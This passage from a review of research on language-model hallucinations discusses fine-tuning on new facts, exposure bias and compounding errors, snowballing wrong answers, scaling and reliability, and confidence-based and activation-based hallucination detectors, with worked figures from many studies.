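| 0.5 | 36.9% | 23.5% | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| 0.7 | 38.1% | 24.9% | 74.8 | 77.9 |

Qin and colleagues report that raising the picture's share removed hallucinations and that lowering it caused them in replies that had been correct. The figures support the first claim much better than the second. Even with a share of only 0.3, both models invented objects less often than with no intervention, so part of the benefit may come from holding the balance steady rather than from adding visual information. The evidence for the second claim consists of individual replies and a slight drop in general quality.

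Giving the picture too large a share made the text ungrammatical, as one would expect if the language part supplies the fluency. Some hallucinations persisted at every setting. Qin and colleagues think the network had lost the relevant detail in those cases before it reached the mixed heads.

### Evidence from newer models

Llama 2 7B dates from 2023, and the cleanest tests of the blind guess used answers of one letter or a few words. Even the biographies and plots came from models fine-tuned on single opening sentences from Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues note that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar. A model may have the right decade for a birth, or the right university but not the subject. Two later papers test related effects in newer models by measuring how fine-tuning on new facts affects the facts a model already had. Neither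 repeats the experiments with B and C or with "I don't know".

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained a model on the facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, and also checked models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one comparison, the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as field of study, were all about people who were new to the model, while the questions about other attributes were about people from the first stage of training. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on that one attribute fell by more than half, even for people whose facts it had learned in the first stage.

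Accuracy depended less on the proportion of unknown people than on whether any known ones remained. When the researchers kept some questions about the field of known people, accuracy fell slowly at first. When they removed all of those questions, it fell steeply, even if they had added only a few about unknown people. Blind guessing is a natural explanation. If the model can't derive the answer from the name in any question of one kind, reading the name never helps, and the model can do as well by learning which answers are common. If a few of those questions are about known people, reading the name helps the model answer them.

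The attention measurements support the same conclusion. Training on unknown people reduced the model's attention to the name as it began to write the fact, and accuracy fell too. Adding a small amount of known material at the end of training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. This links the loss of attention to the errors but doesn't prove that it caused them, because the extra training may have repaired other things as well. The damage also spread to other tasks, mainly those whose questions shared many words with the questions about unknown people.

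*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the blind guess less well. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. In the first epoch or two, a model learned the format of the answers, and its accuracy on the test facts rose to 93%. It then began to memorise the new facts, and its accuracy on the test facts fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

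The blind guess should matter most before a model has memorised the answer, since after that it no longer needs to guess. Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why learning new facts might later cause errors about old ones: a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, a lack of room for more facts, or interference between similar names. To test these, they taught models invented facts about names that looked real, such as "Bergadena", and about random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million new facts about random codes caused almost no such mistakes. A lack of room or a general habit of answering should have caused errors with both kinds of name, which suggests that the cause was interference.

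Interference also suggests remedies other than abstaining. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for diverging from an earlier copy's outputs, its accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and it still learned nearly all the new ones. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the answer format but just 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On a more realistic set of instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, and the two remedies reduced this drop to 1.7 and 0.9 points.

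The experiment with random codes is weaker evidence against a more selective habit. A code like "Loc_fcfb42" looks nothing like "Milan", so a model could learn to answer blindly about codes while still answering properly about cities. "Bergadena" looks like a city, so a habit learned from such names could easily spread to real ones. That would be close to what Kang and colleagues proposed, except that the default would also apply to names the model once handled correctly.

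## How an early error leads to later ones

When a language model writes the wrong year in a biography, that year becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next word. Even one wrong token can make that text unlike anything in the training data. This mismatch, between the correct text a model predicts from in training and the text of its own that it predicts from in use, is called exposure bias, and it is a distribution shift that the model itself creates. The user's question may be ordinary, and the shift begins only with the model's first mistake. If the unfamiliar text then makes another mistake more likely, a small error can grow into a large one.

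### How fast errors could grow

Theorists first studied this problem in machines that imitate people. When a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, the recordings mostly show the view from the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the edge, it encounters views that are rare in the recordings and may steer worse. Arora, El Asri and colleagues point out in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) that ordinary language-model training is the same procedure. The text so far is like the view of the road, choosing the next token is like turning the wheel, and the people who wrote the training text are like the driver.

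This let them borrow a bound from work on imitation learning that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Let ε be the model's average error per step when it continues the expert's text, and T the number of steps. The total error when the model continues its own text then lies between two limits:

$$T\epsilon \le \text{total error} \le T^2\epsilon.$$

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the average number of errors per text is between 0.1 and 10. It is 0.1 if a mistake has no effect on later steps. It reaches 10 if a mistake makes every later token wrong and all the risk falls on the first token, because 10% of the texts then go wrong at the first token and contain 100 errors each. If a mistake still makes every later token wrong but the risk is the same at every step, errors start later and the average is about 5.

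Quadratic growth can happen even in an environment with only three states, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), shows that it is less general than it looks. They consider the probability q that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence. If each step adds at most 1 to the loss, the total loss over T steps is at most Tq. In the older bound, q can be as large as Tε, which gives a bound of T²ε on the total loss. Foster and colleagues prove that training on the usual loss, −log p, controls q directly. With n example sequences, q shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and sequence length adds no further factor. Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the bound on the total loss instead of quadrupling it.

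The proof needs three conditions. Some setting of the model's weights must reproduce the expert exactly, the model must use the same weights at every step, and the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. Transformers meet the second condition, but ordinary text violates the third, because a writer can continue a sentence in many ways. For an expert who varies, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed can again grow with the square of the length, whatever the training method. Growth is linear again if the model can recover from any single bad step without much harm. In their small experiments with text generation, the model's performance depended little on length, though the results were less clear-cut than for a simulated walking robot.

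All these results assume that the model starts from the same kinds of input as in training, so they don't apply when the prompt itself is unfamiliar.

### The argument that long answers must fail

A simpler argument is much better known. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used it to claim that autoregressive language models are doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

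$$(1-e)^n.$$

With a per-token error rate of e = 0.001, the probability of an error-free output is 0.37 at 1,000 tokens and 0.007 at 5,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that the argument assumes a constant e, independent errors, and no recovery after an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

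When one error makes others more likely, the same average error rate produces more errors in the bad answers but also more answers with no errors. Suppose answers are 1,000 tokens long and contain one wrong token on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of answers contain none. If the errors come in runs of ten, there is on average one run for every ten answers, and about 90% of answers contain no errors.

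Allowing for recovery changes the result more. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a two-state version, in which the model is either on course or off course and has some chance of returning. If the model leaves the course with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.1, the share of its tokens that are off course levels off at about 1%. The chance that it never left the course is still 0.37 after 1,000 tokens, so recovery helps only in tasks where a mistake doesn't matter once the model has corrected it.

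An external program that checks each step can let a model recover from its errors. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 90% of the time. Without a checker, it completes a 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets three independent tries at each, the success rate rises to 99.9% per step and 90% for the whole proof. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between models with and without a checker. A different objection, from a comment in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, is that a text can be statistically unlike the training data and still be coherent and true.

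Even if all the premises hold, the formula doesn't say how long an answer can be before it fails. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the length H at which its success rate falls to s is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task falls to one half after 69 steps at p = 0.99 and after 693 steps at p = 0.999. Raising p by 0.9 percentage points therefore allows a task about ten times longer at the same success rate.

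### Do models recover?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether a language model's errors accumulate as it writes, and found little evidence that they do. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages that came either from real articles or from the model itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of the model's own text should be clearly worse, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer. By most automatic measures the gap was about 1% or less, and it did not widen between 20 and 60 tokens. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave continuations of 60-token passages an average of 3.61 when the passage was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. For how well the continuation fitted the passage, the averages were 3.93 and 3.80. That gap of 0.13 was almost the same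 as the gap of 0.12 after 20-token passages.

The model also handled text far worse than its own. When the researchers shuffled the words of a real passage, the quality score for the continuation dropped by 6% to 9%. This drop shrank as the model wrote more, an effect they call self-recovery.

None of these measurements tested whether the text was true, and a model can return to grammatical, on-topic writing while still inventing facts. In one of the samples, the model continues an article about the air force officer Frank Headlam by writing that he was chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and that he flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war.

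Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert and measured how far the original model's predictions were from the copy's. The total error grew faster than the length of the text, and they describe the growth as near-quadratic. But it stayed far below the worst case, which for texts of 512 tokens is 512 times the error that would occur with no accumulation. The measured error exceeded that no-accumulation level by 39% when the program picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, 61% when it always took the most likely token and 70% with beam search. The settings with the most excess error also produced by far the most repetition.

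The two papers may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The plot in Arora et al. indicates that the excess grows in proportion to length. If so, a randomly sampled text of 60 tokens would show an excess of only about 5%, which He et al. could easily have seen as a small and steady gap.

### When the input is unfamiliar as well

Both experiments began with familiar kinds of text. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich studied source sentences from a new domain, where an external shift and exposure bias act together. They trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on laws, software texts, the Koran and subtitles. These systems hallucinated in 1–2% of medical translations and in 33–35% of the others.

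To find out why, they measured how much probability the system gave to translations unrelated to the source. They paired the correct translation of each sentence from the new domains with a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set, and compared the probabilities the system gave to each token of the two. For the first few tokens, the correct translation had clearly higher probabilities. After that, the two were about equally probable. So once the system has started on the wrong sentence, the later probabilities do little to keep it from finishing that sentence.

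With medical source sentences, the later probabilities followed a similar pattern, but the system favored the correct opening much more strongly. In both cases, it relied too heavily on the words it had already produced. This did little harm on familiar sentences because the system rarely started them wrongly. Distribution shift makes a wrong start more likely, and exposure bias then lets the error continue.

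The same pattern helps explain why beam search can do worse when it keeps more partial translations. Suppose the first two tokens of the right translation each have a probability of 0.3, and the first two tokens of a hallucination each have a probability of 0.1. The right translation is then nine times as probable. If each later token has a probability of 0.5 in the right translation and 0.6 in the hallucination, the hallucination becomes more probable after 13 more tokens. A search that keeps only the best partial translation will have dropped the hallucination by then, but a wider search may still have kept it. Wang and Sennrich found more hallucinations with wider searches.

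They also tried a remedy, minimum risk training. The system produces several complete translations ỹ of a source sentence x, and a loss Δ measures how far each one is from the reference y. Training then lowers the average loss, weighted by the probability of each translation:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y).$$

If two translations have losses of 0.9 and 0.4 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their average loss, weighted by probability, is 0.75. Swapping the probabilities lowers it to 0.55. With this kind of training, the system learns from its own output, including its mistakes, which removes the mismatch between training and use. The table gives the share of hallucinations outside the medical domain for the better of the two basic systems.

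| Partial translations kept | Ordinary training | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

With four partial translations, the fall from 33% to 26% was statistically significant. Translation quality outside the medical domain rose from 11.2 to 12.0 BLEU, while on medical text it hardly changed (58.9 and 58.8). Some of the improved translations were still poor. After ordinary training, the system translated a line from the Koran about not listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. After minimum risk training, it wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also useless but at least contains a garbled form of the German word for "denier".

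Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is a partial cause of hallucination under domain shift. That seems right, since four-fifths of the hallucinations remained after training on whole outputs. Some of those may still be due to exposure bias, because the systems had ordinary training first and were then trained on only four sampled translations per sentence. But training on whole outputs can't restore information that the network failed to extract from an unfamiliar source sentence.

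### Defending a wrong answer

An early mistake can also lead a modern language model to make later ones that it would recognise as wrong. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and the ChatGPT model of the time 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime. The rest asked either whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. All the questions take several steps to work out, but the models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 was right on only 17% of the questions and ChatGPT on 40%.

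GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime, then justified this by claiming that 9677 equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Yet when the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. When shown their own false claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The correct answer was always no, so a general tendency to answer no would inflate both figures.

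This differs from exposure bias in the narrow sense, because an answer that begins "No" and then gives a reason is familiar text. The training data must contain millions of such answers. Text that starts with an answer normally goes on to support it, so a model that has learned to continue text plausibly will also support a wrong answer. The kind of self-recovery He and colleagues measured doesn't help here, because the text stays fluent and consistent.

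Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained a false step that it could reject when asked about it separately. Changing how randomly the models chose their tokens made little difference.

An early error does not always spread. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short biographies, then falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The share of true statements in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the first sentence, the share was 91.2% with the falsified opening and 90.8% with the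 original. In unaltered biographies, a false statement made the next one slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1) but had no significant effect on later statements.

This difference probably arises because nothing else in a biography depends on the day the person was born, while a model that calls a prime number composite has to give a false factor to support its answer. Errors seem to spread mainly where later sentences have to agree with them.

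Zhao and colleagues found that longer biographies were less accurate. The share of true statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute this to the model running out of facts it can state reliably. In support, they found that 400-word biographies divided between two topics were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than those on one topic, such as a person's early life. Longer preceding text did not by itself lower accuracy. A section on someone's career was as accurate after 400 words on another topic as after 100. A decline in accuracy over the course of an answer is therefore weak evidence that early errors cause later ones.

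### Mistakes in the record

Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations with a task that needs no outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

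The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own record, in which they could set the share of wrong totals. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an inherited error couldn't lower the score by itself. For example, if the record shows 57 where it should show 55, and the next number is 10, then 67 counts as correct.

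Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong totals in the record rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. One possible explanation is that a record full of mistakes looks like the work of someone who makes mistakes, so the most likely continuation is another mistake. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples.

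Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the models tested. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier totals were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason, because it rewards a model for finishing the task and, like the minimum risk training used for the translation systems, trains it on its own output. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning these models wrote did not refer back to their earlier answers. In models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their answers helped only partly.

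Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations within a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than a handful of numbers at once. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three models are more than a year old. If the errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions. The formula (1 − e)^n still holds as algebra, but these results show that e can be small enough for thousands of steps.

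Adding up a list is much simpler than most real work, where a model must also choose what to do next. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

### Are bigger models less reliable?

The strongest recent claim about spreading errors comes from Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, whose abstract opens with the statement that bigger language models are less reliable. The argument rests on comparing a model M with a stronger model O from the same family, which Chakrabarti calls the oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

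$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x).$$

Averaging δ over the tokens that M might choose gives a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. The average of δ² then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \text{KL}^2 + \text{Var}[\delta].$$

Chakrabarti calls these bias and risk. Suppose M gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while O gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The disagreements are −0.47 and 0.92, their mean is 0.22 and their variance is 0.48. The mean disagreement is small, but which token M happens to draw matters a good deal. On Chakrabarti's account, a fabrication begins when the model draws a token that it rates much too highly and then has to carry on from it. The model's own uncertainty falls halfway back to normal within one token of that point, while the risk takes three to five. (The oracle is only a larger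 language model, so δ measures disagreement with that model and not distance from the truth.)

Chakrabarti tested whether fabrications follow one another by having Qwen3 models write long factual answers. A version of Claude with web search then labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The table covers answers that contained both kinds of claim.

| Model size | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported one | Ratio |
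|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio of the two rates rises with model size, but the difference between them is about 20 percentage points for each of the three larger models. Among those three, the ratio rises because the rate after a supported claim falls. Even just after a fabrication, the largest of these models makes unsupported claims less often than the smallest does at any time.

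These figures also don't prove that one fabrication causes the next, because unsupported claims will cluster in answers about harder subjects anyway. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong removes only part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues removed more of it by comparing each answer with its own average, and found a weaker link in GPT-4o.

Chakrabarti's intervention is better evidence of a cause. Wherever the model gave an unusually low probability to the oracle's most probable token, a program adjusted the model's probabilities for the next few tokens. The adjustment reduced the variance of δ but kept its mean the same, so that it didn't simply give the model the oracle's answer. In six models from three families, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. For the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%.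 The answers stayed about the same length and contained about as many claims.

Chakrabarti acknowledges that these reductions are an upper limit. The method needs a larger model running alongside the smaller one, and the figures come from the setting that turned out best for each model. Four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers each. The experiment shows that the choice of tokens after a divergence affects how many later claims are false, but it doesn't offer a practical way for a model to improve without outside help.

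A further test adjusted the probabilities only between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence, because Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was unsupported. Any change that led the model to write different claims would have made some of them supported. In the table above, half of the claims that followed a fabrication by the 8-billion-parameter model were supported without intervention.

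The headline about bigger models depends on how one measures decline. Chakrabarti estimated the rate of unsupported claims at the start and the end of an answer, and defined degradation as the increase divided by the starting rate. On LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, degradation rose from 13.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 152.8% for the largest. Multiplying out gives the rates at the end:

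| Model size | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

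The largest model is much more reliable than the smallest, and is more accurate even at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the beginning. Its relative increase in errors is large mainly because its starting error rate is low, while a model that starts with a 63% error rate has little room to get worse.

The claim still partly holds after allowing for that. Odds, unlike percentages, have no upper limit, and over the course of an answer the odds of an unsupported claim grew by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest model and 3.1 for the largest. But most of that difference is among the very small models. From 4 billion weights upwards, the factors were 2.7, 2.7, 2.2 and 3.1, with no clear trend.

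On the other two sets of prompts, the largest model also had a lower rate at the end of its answers than the smallest. But it did no better than the 14-billion-weight model, and on questions about topics that real users had raised with chatbots, its answers were less accurate on average (37% of claims supported, compared with 42%). The risk term behaves like the degradation figure. Between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, both the risk term and the bias shrank, but the bias shrank faster, so the risk term's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49%.

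Chakrabarti also ran every model without extended reasoning, the condition in which Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning. A rise in errors over an answer doesn't by itself show that earlier errors caused the later ones, because a model that runs out of well-known facts would produce the same pattern. Larger models start with fewer errors, but these figures don't show that size alone stops those errors from leading to others.

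## Whether a model's own uncertainty gives warning

Someone reading a long, fluent answer needs a way to tell which claims to check. The model's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to get, because nobody has to look anything up. An image classifier's confidence is a single number, the probability of the chosen label. For generated text, researchers use "confidence" for several different measures, which can give conflicting results for the same sentence.

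### Four meanings of confidence

Suppose a model writes this about an obscure engineer: "Ilse Varga was definitely born in the Austrian city of Graz."

| Meaning of confidence | In this sentence |
|---|---|
| Probability of the token "Graz" | 0.95 |
| Probability of the whole sentence | 0.02 |
| Share of ten sampled answers that name Graz | 0.5 |
| Certainty of wording | "definitely" |

The wording expresses no doubt, and the token "Graz" has a high probability because few candidates can follow "Austrian city of". The model was less certain earlier, at "Austrian", which had a probability of only 0.5. The whole sentence has a low probability, but mainly because the model could have phrased the same claim in many other ways. Agreement among samples doesn't depend on phrasing, so it comes closest to measuring how strongly the model favours Graz.

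*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users, and programs that act on a model's output, usually get only the text. They therefore have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. A model with well-calibrated token probabilities can still state its confidence badly, and the reverse can also happen.

### Agreement in meaning

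Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect confabulations, measures agreement among samples. The model first answers the same question several times (ten in their main tests), with only the random seed changing. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would share a group. Finally, a program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and computes the entropy over the groups:

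$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, \ln P(c \mid x).$$

If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c | x), and this works about as well.

Suppose five of ten answers give Varga's birthplace as Graz, three as Budapest and two as Prague. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. It would be 2.30 if every answer named a different place, and 0 if all ten had the same meaning, even in different words. A program can withhold or flag any answer whose entropy is above a threshold.

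Now suppose Varga was born in Linz, but the training data contained the false claim that Varga was born in Graz, and all ten answers repeat it. The entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, so it can't detect an error that every answer repeats. This is why Farquhar and colleagues recommend it only for confabulations.

The method can also group answers incorrectly. A model asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these answers as having different meanings and raised a false alarm.

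### Detection in 2024 and 2026

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In 2024 tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and prompting the model to judge whether its own answer is true scored 0.698. The tests counted every wrong answer, including those the model gives consistently, so they probably understate how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

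Later comparisons are less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Improbability of the answer's tokens | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 |
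| SAPLMA, a classifier that reads activations | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 |

*BEACON* (2026) reports a similar score, 0.595, for semantic entropy alone, and 0.825 for its best run, which combined semantic entropy with 30 other features. These figures don't show that semantic entropy has become less effective. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten. Some of their questions were also multiple-choice or came with a passage that contained the answer, whereas Farquhar and colleagues gave the models no passages. SAPLMA also had the advantage of training on other examples from the same dataset.

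### Calibration before and after preference training

A detector only has to rank answers correctly, but calibration also requires confidence to match accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, models straight from pretraining, even those with under a billion weights, were nearly always well calibrated if they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

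Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the pretraining loss produces this calibration. Suppose that on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives the answer it rates more likely a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements.

By contrast, training that rewards right answers pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is sometimes wrong. Suppose one answer is right in 60% of cases, another is right in the other 40%, and each right answer earns one point. Choosing the first answer 60% of the time earns 0.52 points on average, choosing it 70% of the time earns 0.54, and always choosing it earns 0.60.

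The experiments fit this argument. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many other post-trained models were also miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Written reasoning could instead make a model underconfident. When a pretrained model reasoned before answering school mathematics questions, its most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of its samples gave that answer.

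Stated confidence is also too high on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) asked 11 models for the probability that their answers were right. They gave 88% on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy tests they were underconfident. People show the same pattern, and the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Over the whole age-at-death test, the five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

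Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and there is little public information about newer ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI had published such results for GPT-4.

### Unfamiliar questions

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers only questions like those in the training data. Unfamiliar questions also tend to be harder, and stated confidence exceeded accuracy most on hard questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-32B's confidence separated right from wrong answers on three sets of medical questions. It measured confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options.

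| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.781 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 0.506 |

The specialist questions had ten options each, so guessing would get 10% right. Many of the model's right answers must therefore have been lucky, and no measure of confidence can pick out lucky guesses. The AUROC also doesn't show whether confidence was lower on the specialist questions overall.

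The results for five much larger models are more informative, because these models did far better than chance. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of the specialist questions correctly, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.614, compared with 0.869 on the licensing exam. GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.538 on the specialist questions and 0.842 on the exam. The stated confidence of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was close to useless even on the exam, so unfamiliarity isn't the only problem. The exam figures are rough, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, got only eight of the 200 questions wrong.

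Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated on new material. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence once before it reasons and again afterwards. After training on mathematics, its models were better calibrated on science and trivia questions than models trained to give a single estimate, but some miscalibration remained.

### Reading the activations

Uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text may still affect the network's activations. To build a probe such as SAPLMA, researchers record a model's activations while it processes answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations.

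*HalluShift* (2025) looks instead at how the internal representation changes from layer to layer. This is not a distribution shift in the sense used here, because it compares parts of one network on a single input. The method combines 62 features, which describe changes in activations and attention between layers and the probabilities of the tokens. Nath, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT++*, added 12 more for models that describe pictures. One of them measures how well an early layer's activations agree with a late layer's:

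$$c = \frac{\cos(h_{\text{early}}, h_{\text{late}}) + 1}{2}.$$

If the two point in the same direction, c is 1, and if they are at right angles, c is 0.5. Nath and colleagues expect less agreement when a model invents something. They report that AUROC improves over the original method by up to 64% on picture captions, but by only about 3% on text questions.

Some of the apparent success of such detectors comes from how researchers built the test data. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put a right and a wrong answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers scored 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

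In the same comparison, HalluShift scored between 0.31 and 0.52, which is no better than chance. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu reduced it to a single distance between two layers, so they tested its central idea rather than the full method.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu got mixed results from probes. On HaluBench, where the prompts don't contain the answers, SAPLMA and their own probe both scored 0.91, though comparing the wording alone still gave 0.77. On RAGTruth, a set of texts that models wrote from supplied documents, both probes were near chance. Li and colleagues, however, got 0.70 to 0.78 from SAPLMA on RAGTruth. They let each model write its own answers and had GPT-4o mini label them, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used existing answers with labels from experts. It is unclear which difference explains the higher scores.

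### Detectors under shift

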